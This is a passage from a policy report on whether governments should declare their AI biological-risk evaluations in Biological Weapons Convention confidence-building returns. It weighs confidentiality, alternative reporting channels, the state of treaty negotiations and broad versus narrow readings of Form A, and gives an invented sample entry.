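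His warning about completeness does apply to AI tests. The more fully a state describes its defensive research, the easier it is for a reader to see what is missing. Six weeks later, the *New York Times* revealed biodefense projects that the United States had left out of its returns, which gave critics reason to distrust this argument. The argument may have been self-serving, but it still seems sound where a return names particular pathogens.

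### Classified work and company secrets

Officials cannot put classified information in a declaration that goes to every other state party, whatever they think about transparency. They can usually acknowledge a program while keeping its contents secret. The existence of NBACC, the American biodefense center, was public even when planners intended to classify all its work.

The forms make some allowance for this. Form C includes a recommendation that applied research should be unclassified "to the extent possible, without infringing on national and commercial interests". That recommendation is about publishing research, however, and part 2 of Form A has no explicit exemption for classified programs. A state that leaves something out on security grounds must judge for itself how much it may omit.

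In *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) look at how new technology could improve the treaty's reporting. They observe that states have no common norms for balancing transparency with confidentiality. Each government decides how to balance them for itself, which makes disclosures hard to compare and can erode confidence even among states that comply with the treaty.

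AI developers may reasonably object if a government shares the weaknesses of their unreleased models with their competitors' governments. Testers get early access to models by agreement, so a company that objects might provide less of it, and the testers would then know less about the threat.

Mahley made a similar case for biotechnology companies in 2001. He argued that a plant's total capacity can reveal the size of its market, and that the arrangement of its equipment can reveal how it achieves its efficiency. Even a company that used every protection in the draft protocol could not be sure that visitors wouldn't work out something valuable from what they saw.

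A government has much more control over what it discloses in a written return than during a visit. It can write that it tested "models from several commercial developers", because part 2 does not require the names of the products examined. It does have to say whether industry carries out part of the program under contract, but a company that lends a model for testing is not obviously a contractor. By April, many of the models tested the year before will be on sale, and some of the testing agreements are public. Commercial confidentiality therefore justifies leaving out product names and technical weaknesses. It would justify leaving out the whole program only if a company had given access on the condition that the government not disclose the tests, and a government should think hard before accepting that condition.

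### The biodefense label

Declaring the tests might also change how people see the institute that runs them. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, but if the United States declared CAISI's tests on Form A, part 2, the center would appear in a list of national biological defense programs, possibly a few pages from a military laboratory. An accuser could then accurately quote the American government's own declaration as evidence that a body which presents itself as a technical standards office is part of the country's biological defense program. Most listeners would not know what the form covers.

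Mahley made a similar argument about visits to laboratories. He warned that governments or competitors with "economic or political agendas of disruption" could make unfounded allegations, which the accused could refute only by giving up commercial or security information. Companies would probably have been harmed by the time they did so. He added that a facility might attract suspicion by invoking its right to protect information. An entry on AI tests that ended with "further details withheld" could attract suspicion in the same way.

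The biodefense label could also put off people whose help the testers need. A university virologist who is happy to write questions for a safety institute may be reluctant to appear in a defense program. A foreign institute in a joint test might have to explain to its own ministry whether it is now doing biodefense. The association would be formal, because the program's organization diagram has to include the individual facilities taking part.

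The size of these effects is hard to predict. Civilian ministries already appear on the form, as in the German return, and a state could add a sentence explaining what its institute does. Accusers can also point to an omission, as Russia did with the laboratories in Ukraine. Losing scientists' goodwill seems a more realistic danger than a propaganda campaign, at least for a small institute that depends on academics. The worry is less convincing for the UK AI Security Institute, which already employs people from the intelligence agencies.

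### Declaring when others do not

Mahley complained that most visits under the protocol would take place in the states least likely to have weapons programs. Critics of the CBMs could similarly complain that a conscientious state discloses information in its declarations every year and may receive little in exchange.

The participation figures seem to support keeping the tests out of the declarations. Smith and colleagues report that only 60 of the 189 states parties have submitted a return every year since 2020. Another 76 did so in some of those years, and 53 in none. As of mid-2025, 35 had never submitted a return.

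The exchange is probably less one-sided than these numbers make it look. Smith and colleagues find that analysts attribute the gaps less to political resistance than to staff shortages, administrative burdens and a lack of continuity in the offices responsible. Most of the silent states presumably have no program for testing advanced AI models, so they have no tests to withhold. It matters more whether the few countries capable of serious testing would declare it. Given what China and Russia have left out of their returns so far, the first state to declare AI tests should not expect either of them to do the same.

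A lack of reciprocity alone, though, is a weak reason for a state to leave the tests out of its declarations. A state loses something by disclosing more than others do only if its entry reveals valuable information, which depends on how much detail the entry contains.

### What five levels of detail would give away

Suppose a country's technology ministry runs a program to test AI models for biological risk. The table shows five statements its government could make, each more specific than the last. The right-hand column applies if the tests count as biodefense.

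| Level of detail | What the government would write | Does Form A, part 2 ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "We tested AI models for biological risk in 2026." | Yes |
| Sponsor and budget | "The technology ministry ran the program. It cost €6 million, of which the defense ministry paid €1.5 million." | Yes |
| Types of test | "We used examinations, red-teaming, a written trial and a bench trial with a harmless bacterium." | Yes, in summary |
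| Agents and tasks | "The tests covered four named pathogens and the steps needed to produce each." | Types of agent, for each facility declared; individual tasks, no |
| Results by model | "Model A helped novices with two of the steps, and one method defeated its safeguards." | No |

A standard for company reports gives some idea of which details specialists consider safe to publish. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for what AI developers should disclose about their chemical and biological evaluations. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and changed or removed criteria that looked too sensitive. The standard is a limited guide to treaty declarations because it covers only examinations, which it calls benchmarks, and they warn that it is not sufficient for red-teaming or uplift trials. They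 were also mainly concerned with what a company might give away, whereas a government's choice of tests can reveal what it fears. Still, if specialists would let a company publish a detail, a government needs a good reason to keep the same kind of detail from other governments.

An adversary would learn nothing new from a declaration that the program exists if the country had already announced it, as Britain and the United States have. A country that had kept its testing quiet would reveal, by declaring it, that it takes the threat seriously. A terrorist group might then conclude that chatbots are worth trying, but it could already have got that idea from the industry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several major developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

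The budget would give an adversary a rough measure of the effort. One year's figure means little, but returns come out annually, and an adversary might infer from a sudden tripling that the testers had found something alarming. Terrorists could not use the figures. In this example, the defense ministry's €1.5 million would be most useful to a propagandist who wanted to call the institute military.

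An adversary could judge from the types of test how much the country is likely to know. If the country had run only examinations, for instance, it probably would not know whether novices could do the work in a laboratory, but a weapons program could not easily exploit that gap. A terrorist group would learn only that the testers used standard methods. McCaslin and colleagues propose that companies publish much more about their examinations, including the number and format of the questions, the qualifications of human graders, the exact version of the model and which safeguards were active.

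The danger rises sharply when the government names agents and tasks. An adversary would see which pathogens the country worries about and could consider others. It could also compare successive returns to see what testers had added or dropped. A terrorist group would have a specialists' shortlist of weapons work that AI might make easier. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to describe the threat they have in mind, but in general terms. Their example answer describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science education and about $15,000. They also ask for a sample question, but in their mock example they black out the pathogen, the trait to be modified, the genes involved and hundreds of words of laboratory procedure.

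The security objection does conflict with the form where the facility sheet requires the types of microbes and toxins studied. A government that tested a model on particular pathogens might feel obliged to name them. It could reasonably give broad groups instead, such as "viruses and bacterial toxins", which would be close to what the STREAM standard treats as publishable. Readers would then know the general scope of the work without getting a list of priorities. A very narrow program would be harder to describe safely, because if the testers had studied only one pathogen, even naming its group might reveal too much.

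The detailed results would be the most useful part of a declaration to terrorists, who would learn which model to choose, which steps it could help with and how to defeat its safeguards. An adversary state would save only some effort, because it could test any model on sale with its own biologists. It could not otherwise obtain results for an unreleased model or one without safeguards, so it would gain more from those.

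Some of this information is safer to publish than it looks. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to publish a model's scores, usually its average and its best, along with the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty. They would let a company omit the methods that defeated its safeguards if it shared them with an independent third party, which would provide a statement for the published report. On their approach, an overall score is therefore less sensitive than the name of a pathogen in one of the questions. A government might still hesitate to publish scores for several companies' models side by side, because that would create a ranking that no single developer's report contains. The form does not request results, so the government can leave them out.

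### Who can read a restricted return

Supporters of declarations also answer these worries by pointing out that a state can let only other states parties see its return. This protects against terrorists and, at least officially, keeps the information from journalists and rival companies, so it reduces the information hazard and eases some of the developers' concerns.

Restricting a return to states parties does not keep it from the governments that cause the most concern. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea are all states parties and can read it as easily as Britain's allies can. A propagandist in one of these governments could also quote from it, and the accused state might then have to publish the rest to show the context. No one can be confident that a document available to 189 governments will stay private. A return is an especially poor place for facts about open-weight models, since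 those facts would still be useful if the return leaked years later.

An official should therefore write only what the government would willingly give Moscow. For an institute that already works openly, this rules out very little at the first three levels. A state suspected of having a weapons program has its own scientists and can buy access to the same commercial models, so a summary of another country's test methods would hardly advance its work. The official would still have to describe agents broadly and leave out any method of defeating safeguards.

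The hardest case is a secret project whose existence is sensitive. For example, an intelligence agency might have obtained a foreign company's unreleased model and be testing it for biological risks. Even a vague entry might prompt that company's government to look for the leak. The testing government could protect the project by declaring its public institute and omitting the secret work, but its return would then be incomplete. If other states discovered the omission, they would have reason to doubt the rest of the return, including the parts that were true.

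## The case for reporting the tests by another route

Several of the objections to declaring AI tests apply only to declaring them on the biodefense form. A government may dislike seeing its technology institute listed near a military laboratory, or may have no microbes to report, and still be willing to tell other governments what it tests and why. It could do so in another document or at a meeting, and keep Form A, part 2 for laboratories until states parties agree on wording that fits AI.

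Diplomats already use or have proposed most of the possible channels for sharing information about biology in general. The idea that these channels could also be used to report AI tests is an inference. The channels differ most in who would hear about the tests and how many governments would have to agree first.

| Channel | Who would learn of the tests | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary note attached to the return | All states parties, and the public if the state publishes the return | One government's decision |
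| Form C or Form E | The same readers | One government's decision and a generous reading of the form |
| Working paper | Anyone | One government's decision and a meeting to submit it to |
| Briefing at a BWC meeting | Delegates who attend | A speaker and a room |
| Visit or peer review | The invited states | A willing host, willing visitors and money |
| Exchange among AI institutes | Partner institutes | Agreement on confidentiality |
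| Bilateral dialogue | One other government | Agreement to discuss biological testing |
| New question on a revised form | All states parties | Consensus at a review conference |

### Adding to the annual return

A voluntary note would be the simplest route. Most states email their returns as PDF files, so an official could easily add a page on AI testing. The page could include the same basic facts as a useful entry on the biodefense form, and a statement that the government does not consider the work a biodefense program.

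Russia has set a precedent of sorts. In August 2025, it said that its returns include information the forms do not require, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2025). It was speaking in the Working Group that the 2022 review conference set up to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty. The US government complains that Russia's returns leave out its defense ministry's biological sites, so the example also shows that a state can volunteer information without addressing other states' concerns.

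A note might not find many readers either. In a poll of about 60 participants at a late 2024 workshop for officials who handle the returns, 29% said they never looked at other countries' returns, 30% said they hardly ever did, and 7% said they did so regularly. Intelligence analysts may read the returns more closely, but the poll suggests that many governments would miss a note at the back of an attachment. But 77% of the same officials saw value in discussing returns together.

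Form C, which covers the publication of research, would suit work that is already public. Britain could list the UK AI Security Institute's trends report there, and the United States could list the Los Alamos trial. Neither entry would disclose anything new, though a foreign official might learn of the work from it. Classified tests would not appear on the form.

Form E covers laws, regulations and other measures. A state could use it to describe the rules or agreements that give its testers access to companies' models. Other governments would then know that an institute can run tests, but not whether it has run any or what they involved. In the August 2025 debate, Britain said it could favor expanding Forms A, E and G. It mentioned transparency and "One Health", an approach that links human and animal health, but not AI.

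### Papers and briefings in Geneva

A working paper gives a government much more room to explain why a civilian institute tests models, what the institute does with the results and which work it will not discuss, without fitting any of this under a biodefense heading. The UN posts these papers publicly. In the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the group's chair, the Brazilian diplomat Frederico Meyer, proposed inviting states parties to submit papers and presentations on their approaches to emerging technologies. States can already do this, so an institute would not have to wait for the group to finish.

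A briefing lets the audience ask questions. The program that UNODA (2026) published for the Working Group's August 2026 session included a 45-minute event on advanced AI and biological risk. Speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory were to tell states parties what current systems can and cannot do and how quickly that is changing. The only other listed speaker came from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. No government testing institute was on the panel, although one could have described its work in the same format.

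Attendance would be a problem. Some delegations had only one person available for most of that week, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie. Spoken answers are also hard to compare with what a government says two years later. An institute could largely solve both problems by submitting a short working paper and then taking questions on it.

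The Working Group is also negotiating a permanent body, open to all states parties, to review science and technology. In August 2026, delegates provisionally agreed that it should report every year. If states parties create it, governments could use it to give regular briefings on AI tests. But the body would focus on what the technology can do, and a government could discuss that at length while saying little about its own classified program.

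### Visits by other states

Germany suggested in the August 2025 debate that states could add peer reviews of legislation and visits to laboratories to their annual returns. Argentina said it had explored peer review through the Organization of American States. *U.S. Approach to the Working Group* (2023) also found potential value in voluntary visits for exchanges between experts and reviews of how a country carries out the treaty.

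Visitors to an AI institute could question the staff, ask who sets their priorities and watch them run a test with harmless questions. They might learn more about the institute's purpose than they could from any form. It would be harder to find out what the institute tested last month, because there is little to see in an office full of computers and the host would decide which records to open. A bench trial would be easier to show, because visitors could inspect the laboratory and check that the organism was the one the government had described.

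Under Meyer's draft, the states that organized such activities would pay for them, and the treaty's support unit would keep a shared record of the lessons. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that states have disagreed about voluntary visits for years. Some think the visits distract from formal verification, while others see them as a way to try out ideas for it.

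### Talking to fewer governments

Government AI institutes could share details with one another that are too sensitive to include in a declaration under the Convention. British and American testers, for example, could compare question sets, grading methods and the techniques that defeated a model's safeguards, provided the companies had consented. Specialists at each institute could then judge whether a test made sense for its stated purpose. But institutes are most likely to share such material with partners they already trust, so an exchange would do the least to reassure countries that are most suspicious of each other. It would also leave out countries with no institute.

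Rival governments could discuss their tests through a bilateral channel. The United States and China announced an AI dialogue in September 2026, and either side could propose adding biological testing. They could name the bodies that run their tests, say whether their militaries take part, and agree on whom to call if the press reported a secret test. They could also discuss matters that neither would want to disclose to the other states parties. But both governments would have to want to talk, and China has twice declined to meet about its compliance with the treaty.

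Other states would get nothing from this unless the two governments chose to inform them. A private understanding might even make a third country more suspicious, particularly if it learned that the two had exchanged information on biological tests and kept it from everyone else.

### Changing the form

A new question on the form would avoid many of these difficulties. Every state party could be asked whether any public body had tested AI models for biological risks during the year and, if so, for what purpose, by what broad methods and with what laboratory work. The states could then read one another's answers to the same question. Placing the question outside the biodefense section would also avoid labeling the tests as biodefense.

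States parties change the forms by consensus at review conferences. They last did so in 2011, when they deleted Form D, on promoting contacts between scientists, along with parts of other forms, and made some other changes. The United Nations' *Final document of the 7th Review Conference* (2011) includes the revised forms in an annex. Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, told the Working Group that these changes were very minor and that the current system largely dates from 1991.

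No form has changed since then, although in 2012 and 2013 states parties discussed how to increase participation, and from 2018 to 2020 they discussed the number and quality of returns. Part of the reason is that states disagree about which meetings can take decisions. CBW Events reports that some think only a review conference can, while others think a conference can delegate its powers to the annual meetings.

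States also want different things from a revision. A shorter form would be easier to complete but would give readers less information, and a longer one might discourage states that already struggle to complete the forms. Bhutan asked the support unit to consult those states before anyone changed the forms. Guthrie found few specific proposals for new content. The most prominent is Russia's proposal to add a section on military medical and biological activities in other countries to Form A, part 2. Russia did not name Ukraine when it presented the idea in August 2025, but the proposal closely matches its complaint about the laboratories there. Russia also wants Form G to cover factories that make animal vaccines.

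This makes a question about AI harder to negotiate. A government that proposes one should expect Russia to ask for its own section in return, and the United States would have an obvious reason to refuse.

There was reasonable support in the August 2025 debate for at least reviewing the forms. Ireland said the forms had to capture technological developments, and supported a review every five years, with an earlier one possible. Switzerland wanted to examine each form in detail and consider new ones. Iran objected to a new review process, saying that in practice the forms were already being updated without one, although they had not changed in 14 years. No delegation proposed a question on AI that afternoon, though one would fit easily within Ireland's request.

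Meyer's October 2025 draft kept the review, which would begin at the next review conference, be open to all interested states parties, and take place once in every five-year cycle. Participants could discuss amendments to existing forms and possible new ones, "including but not limited to the proposals already made". Under the draft, the support unit would also train officials, improve the online system and compile factual information from the returns. States that have difficulty with the forms would be encouraged to submit partial returns as a first step.

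A review that begins only in 2027 might not change any form for years. In August 2026, Meyer warned that some of the group's decisions might have to wait for the 2032 review conference, and said the group might need to find ways for the 2027 conference to put them into effect immediately. Unless the group finds a way to do this for changes to the forms, governments may have tested several more generations of models before the forms include a question about the tests.

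### The American proposal for binding declarations

In a working paper that the Biden administration revised in January 2024, the United States asked the Working Group to consider whether and how to turn some or all of the CBM topics into annual declarations legally required of every state party. It argued that transparency would be much more useful if it were compulsory, because many countries send returns only now and then or not at all.

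The paper's list of topics includes biodefense programs but not AI. Making the current biodefense form binding would therefore leave the same doubt about AI tests, with more serious consequences for a state that guessed wrong. The paper also said that states should not have to disclose national security information or confidential business information. A government could use that exception to withhold details of a test, and perhaps the existence of a classified one, while meeting its legal duty.

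The United States separated these declarations from verification, by which it meant measures to help states judge whether others were complying. It opposed routine inspections of biological facilities, partly because a state with a weapons program could leave the weapons site off its declaration. That argument is even stronger for AI tests, because a state can run them on almost any powerful computer.

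Under Meyer's draft, a further working group would consider mandatory declarations and report to the review conference after next. It isn't clear that the US government still wants such declarations. At the August 2026 session, according to CBW Events, the US delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. The paper is good evidence of what the US government was prepared to discuss under President Biden, but much weaker evidence of what it would accept now.

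### What the United States means by AI verification

At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Trump announced a separate, American-led initiative to use AI to monitor compliance with the treaty. In October, the United States (2025) asked other countries to join it in developing "trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcing, verifying and implementing the treaty. Its statement did not explain how the tools would work or mention declaring AI work, whether American or foreign.

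In *Artificial Intelligence*, Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), writing in their own names for the US National Defense University, suggest what such tools might do. Some models could distinguish engineered organisms from natural ones by their genetic sequences. Other systems could look for suspicious patterns in purchases of laboratory equipment and in scientific collaborations, or combine health and environmental data to spot an unusual outbreak. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano warn that using such tools could show an adversary how other countries detect violations.

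These proposals use AI to watch for biological weapons. Testing whether AI could help someone make such weapons is a separate activity, and a state could support the American plan without reporting any tests. But a model that can recognize an engineered pathogen needs a lot of biological knowledge, so governments asked to trust it could reasonably want to know how the United States had tested it for misuse.

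The plan was still under discussion in August 2026, when the United States and Germany scheduled an event on AI tools during the Working Group's session. According to the program, some practical applications would be possible in the near term, while others would need more mature models and better data. Fuller annual returns could supply some of that data.

### Where the negotiations stand

Adding a question to the form depends on a slow and fragile negotiation. The Working Group decides by consensus, and the 2022 conference had hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. When its December 2025 session closed, delegates had only just reached page 21 of the chair's 29-page draft and had agreed on about half the text (CBW Events, 2025). They arranged an extra session for February 2026.

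The annual meeting of states parties the following week went worse. It was scheduled for 15 to 17 December but closed on its first day. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records no consensus on either the program of work or the rules of procedure. The meeting did set the dates for 2026. The week in February came out of the time planned for August, so the group gained no working days.

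The session of 17 to 21 August started badly too. Delegations reopened passages they had accepted in informal talks, and Meyer ended the first day early. They made more progress after he divided the hardest subjects among small groups. Peru led the group on CBMs, where the main difficulty was balancing changes to the forms against voluntary measures such as visits.

On the last day, Peru offered a compromise. At lunchtime, Iran and the United States both asked for more time. A United Nations transcript shows that Australia also asked for more time that afternoon, because its small delegation had not been able to follow every group. Australia then sent word that it could accept the paragraph, and the meeting approved it. That provisionally completed the section on CBMs. If states parties do not adopt the whole report, none has to stand by its agreement to any part.

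By the end of the session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The rest includes old disputes over sanctions and over when the treaty's new bodies would need consensus. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding".

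The group's final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, followed by the annual meeting of states parties from 14 to 16 December. The Tenth Review Conference is due in 2027 but had no confirmed dates as of early October 2026. The annual meeting is supposed to set them, but it will need consensus to do so, and last year's meeting could not agree on its own rules.

### Whether separate reports would add up

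The main objection to all the voluntary channels is that their results would be hard to compare, because each government would choose what to report and how. One might write a page about its tests, another might send a speaker to Geneva, and a third might tell only its allies. A state with a worrying program could publish a friendly paper about its civilian institute and never mention its military one, and without a standard form, readers could not point to a field it had left blank.

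The objection has merit, but the existing forms do not produce fully comparable answers either. Feakes told the Working Group that states interpret some of the questions differently, particularly on the cover sheet. A shared form makes omissions easier to spot, but it does not ensure that states answer completely or in the same way.

Supporters of the voluntary route can reply that it could begin at once. Britain could attach a note to the return due in April 2027 without seeking consent from Russia, Iran or any other state. A few willing governments could also agree on common headings so that their notes were comparable. A participant that left a heading blank could then expect to be asked why. States outside the group could ignore the arrangement, as many of them ignore the present forms.

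Early notes might also help a later revision. Delegates considering a question on AI could read real answers and see which headings had caused trouble. Governments might treat the notes as a reason to put off changing the form, but after 15 years without a revision, it would be hard to blame voluntary reporting for the delay.

A more awkward problem is that states may not be free to choose the voluntary route. If Form A, part 2 already covers AI tests, a state that reports them only in a working paper has still submitted an incomplete return.

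## Whether Form A already covers AI evaluations

A government that reports its AI tests only in a working paper or a voluntary note is assuming that Form A, part 2 does not cover them. The wording allows either reading, because the United Nations' published text does not define "biological defence" or mention computers, software or AI models.

A state says on the opening sheet whether it has "any national programmes to conduct biological defence research and development". An AI test therefore belongs in the return if it counts as research or development, has biological defense as its purpose, and forms part of a national program. People can reasonably disagree about each condition.

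### The broad reading

The form's list of biodefense activities ends with "other related research", which on a broad reading covers AI tests. The wording that activities "would include" the named subjects also suggests that those subjects are examples. One of them, physical protection, covers masks, suits and air filters, which an engineer can work on without touching a microbe. Another, the study of pathogenicity and virulence, examines the threat itself, as an AI test does.

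If the wording can be read two ways, the reading under which other governments learn more also better fits part 2's stated aim of transparency. An official who counts only the kinds of research that were familiar when states last revised the forms will leave out more each year.

Part 2 also applies to programs on a state's territory or "under its jurisdiction or control anywhere". A government therefore can't avoid declaring a biodefense program by moving it to a civilian ministry, a contractor or a site abroad. But AI tests fall under Part 2 only if they count as biodefense, and this phrase doesn't establish that they do.

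The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs advises asking counter-terrorism and homeland security ministries, which gives the broad reading similarly limited support. The advice adds more people to ask but doesn't settle whether putting questions to a chatbot is biological research. Of the guide's sample letters to health, agriculture and defense ministries, only the defense letter contains a specific request for the part 2 information.

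Governments sometimes describe AI research as part of biological security. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*, which covers June 2023 to June 2025, lists AI among the research areas that could "unlock new biosecurity solutions". This only weakly supports the view that Form A covers AI evaluations, because the quoted passage is about AI helping defenders, and the strategy deals with natural outbreaks as well as weapons.

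### The narrow reading

Lawyers often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering more things of the same kind. The nine subjects before "other related research" all concern microbes, toxins or ways of dealing with them. If "related" meant anything that bears on the risk of a biological attack, a state might have to declare its studies of how terrorists recruit chemists and biologists. Form F's list of past weapons work ends with the same phrase, after production, weaponization and stockpiling, so the drafters may have used it simply to round off a list.

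The facility sheet fits this reading well, since it has questions about containment space and microbes but none about computing power or the number of models tested. Its content is good evidence of what the drafters had in mind in 1991, but much weaker evidence that they meant to exclude a kind of threat research that did not yet exist.

A more serious doubt is whether testing a company's product is biodefense research. A government that checks a chatbot before release and tells the developer what to fix is acting rather like a transport agency that crash-tests a car. The agency applies a standard method and reports the result, which few people would call research.

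Biodefense programs do evaluate products, however. The German armed forces' microbiology institute included the evaluation and production of diagnostic test kits in its declared work. The comparison is limited because a test kit is a defense, while a chatbot may be a source of danger. How the government uses the results seems a better guide. The test looks like consumer protection if officials use the results only to get a product fixed, but like threat characterization if they also use them to decide which vaccines or detectors to fund.

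The order of the questions on the form also matters, because the list describes what biodefense programs do and so becomes relevant only once a state has such a program. "Other related research" clearly covers a chatbot test that scientists in a declared program run as part of their work. But if a separate AI institute runs the same test, its government must first decide whether the institute is conducting a biodefense program, and the phrase is of little use in deciding that.

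### Definitions that states never adopted

The BWC Ad Hoc Group, which held talks on a protocol to the treaty, tried to define biodefense. One of its drafts described a program designed to "detect and assess the impact" of a biological attack and to prevent or reduce that impact. An AI test fits the part about prevention fairly well but the part about assessment less well, because testers usually ask whether someone could carry out an attack, not what damage it would do.

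Another draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group referred to activities "for the direct purpose of protecting or defending" people, animals or plants. The word "direct" could have excluded many AI tests, since they protect people only if a company or government acts on the results. Another of the group's texts would have required declarations only for defense facilities working on microbes, toxins or materials that imitate them. That would have exempted an office that runs question sets, but not a laboratory where novices grow *E. coli*.

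All this wording was in square brackets, which meant that states had not agreed on it. The negotiations failed in 2001 (Dando and Whitby, 2025), so none of it took effect. Nothing in Form A limits it to work on microbes or toxins, and a supporter of the broad reading can point out that some negotiators thought such a limit had to be written down. But those negotiators were drafting a legally binding instrument that provided for visits, and may have wanted tighter limits for that reason.

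### Five cases

The two readings lead to different answers for most kinds of test. In the table, "must" refers to the political commitment states parties made at their review conferences.

| Test | Broad reading | Narrow reading | Who would declare it | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set run by a civilian AI institute | Must, if it serves biodefense | Need not | The institute's government | How officials use the results |
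| Red-teaming by a defense laboratory | Must | May; must if a declared biodefense program pays | The laboratory's government | Which budget pays |
| Bench trial at a national laboratory | Must | May with a harmless microbe; must with a dangerous one | The laboratory's government | The purpose of the trial, then the organism |
| Test by a private contractor with state money | Must, if the state bought it for biodefense | Need not, unless a declared program pays | The government that pays | What the state paid for |
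| Joint test by two allied governments | Both must | Neither need, unless a declared program pays | Each government, for its own share | Each government's purpose and money |

The question set is the hardest case. A civilian institute might run the same questions on every new model, mainly so that developers can improve their safeguards. Its government may declare this work, but omitting it would not break any clear commitment. That would no longer be true if a security ministry commissioned the questions to help it plan defenses against an attack.

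Red-teaming by a defense laboratory is easier to classify, because the laboratory may well be on the form already. If the biodefense budget paid for the red-teaming and the official leaves it out, the program's declared total will either be wrong or include money for work that the return does not describe. But if the laboratory is checking a chatbot that the army wants to buy for office work, and asks a few biological questions among many others, that is procurement and the government need not declare it.

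The biosecurity purpose that Romero-Severson and colleagues gave for the Los Alamos bench trial sounds like biodefense, but the laboratory funded the trial from its own research budget and the bacterium was harmless. An American official could therefore defend leaving it out of Form A. Declaring it would be better, because its stated purpose is public and the work took place at a national security laboratory.

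Hiring a private contractor does not exempt the work from Form A, which has several questions about contracted research. The contractor does not file a return, so the official completing the form has to find out what the government bought. A contract to test models for biological risk is different from a general grant that a company later spends on checking its own product. A test that a company runs entirely with its own money and for its own reasons is not part of a national program, even though it takes place on the state's territory.

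Joint tests create a risk that each government will leave the declaration to the other. The form has no field for a foreign partner. Each government should enter only its own money and staff, so that a reader who adds up the two returns doesn't count any twice. Before returns are due in April, the allies should also agree on whether the form covers these tests. If one declares a joint biodefense program and the other reports that it has no program, a foreign analyst could reasonably suspect that one of the returns is wrong.

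### A sample entry

The invented technology ministry program described earlier cost €6 million, including €1.5 million from the defense ministry. Suppose a team of 20 runs it inside a national AI institute with 200 staff and a €60 million budget. The team spends €4.2 million itself and pays contractors the other €1.8 million. On the broad reading, the government's entry might look like this.

| Field | Sample entry | Does the field suit the program? |
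|---|---|---|
| Any national program? | Yes | Yes |
| Objectives | To learn whether AI models could help someone make or use a biological weapon, and to plan defenses | Yes |
| The nine named subjects, from prophylaxis to decontamination | None | No |
| Other related research | Examinations, red-teaming, a written trial and a bench trial of AI models | Yes |
| Total funding and sources | €6 million: technology ministry €4.5 million, defense ministry €1.5 million | Yes |
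| Share spent on contractors | 30% | Yes |
| Contracted work | Red-teaming by a large consultancy (€1.2 million); bench trial at a university with harmless *E. coli* (€0.6 million) | Yes |
| Organization diagram | Both ministries, the institute, the team and both contractors | Yes |
| Facility name and location | The team's office, with its address and coordinates | Yes |
| Laboratory floor area | Zero at every level | No |
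| Staff | 20: 2 military and 18 civilian; 12 scientists, 6 engineers, no technicians, 2 administrators | Yes |
| Scientific disciplines | Computer science, statistics, microbiology, virology | Yes |
| Contractor staff at the facility | None | Yes |
| Facility funding | Both ministries; research €4.2 million, development zero, test and evaluation zero | Partly |
| Publications | Summaries published, test questions withheld; two reports last year | Yes |
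| Microbes and toxins studied | None handled at the facility; test questions covered viruses and bacterial toxins | Partly |
| Outdoor aerosol studies | Not applicable; none took place | No |

Most of the general fields can be answered sensibly, but the ones designed for laboratories cause problems. A foreign analyst would see a biodefense program with two military staff, several biologists and no laboratory. The facility spends €210,000 per employee, which is a lot for an office. Much of that might go on computing, but the form has no field for explaining this. An analyst who already distrusted the country might conclude that it was hiding a laboratory.

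The zeros would also be slightly misleading, because the program did involve growing bacteria, though at a university. The university does not get a facility sheet because the bench trial uses a tiny share of its resources, so the trial appears only in the answer about contracted work. That part of the form has no question about the organism, but the official should name it anyway.

Answering "none" to all nine named subjects could also look bad, because a reader would see a program that studies only what an attacker could do and develops no vaccines, detectors or treatments. The objectives field is the best place to explain how the government uses the results.

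An AI tester might put the whole budget under "test and evaluation," which could cause a different misunderstanding. A reader would expect that field to cover trials of equipment because it sits beside research and development, and Form F uses the same words in its list of past offensive work. The sample therefore counts the money as research. An official could also add a line of explanation, as Germany did when it added "education and training" to the funding areas for its microbiology institute.

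### What "substantial proportion" means for a small team

The government in this example completes a facility sheet for the team, but it might have a good argument that it doesn't need to. The form requires a sheet only for a facility that devotes "a substantial proportion of its resources" to the program. It gives no percentage and doesn't specify whether a facility is a team, a building or a whole institute.

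If the team counts as the facility, all of its resources go to the program, so the team needs a sheet. If the institute counts as the facility, the program accounts for 10% of its staff and 7% of its budget, which many officials would not call substantial. Germany set a precedent for choosing the smaller unit when it completed a sheet for the Centre for Biological Security, part of the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health institute.

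The introduction to part 2 adds to the problem by setting a different test. It requires information about government facilities in which the program "is concentrated", which depends on how much of the program takes place at the facility. "Substantial proportion" depends instead on how much of the facility's work belongs to the program. The AI institute spends 70% of the program's money, so the program is clearly concentrated there, even though it is only a small part of the institute's work.

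Without a facility sheet, other governments would not learn the team's size, its scientific disciplines, its publication policy or the types of microbes and toxins in its questions. They would still see the program's objectives, its funding, the share contracted out and a diagram that includes the institute. The threshold therefore reduces the detail in a declaration but does not excuse a state from making one. The German interior ministry's entry for two workshops shows how little detail a declaration may contain. Contractors received all of the money, and the ministry answered "n.a." for facility sheets.

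The threshold can also produce odd results. A team of three in a separate office would need a sheet, while a team of 20 inside a large institute might not. The sheet applies to private facilities too, so if the red-teaming contractor were a small firm that earned most of its income from this program, the government would have to describe the firm in detail, possibly while saying much less about its own institute. To avoid these results, a government could treat any team with its own budget and manager as the facility.

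### Who could settle the meaning

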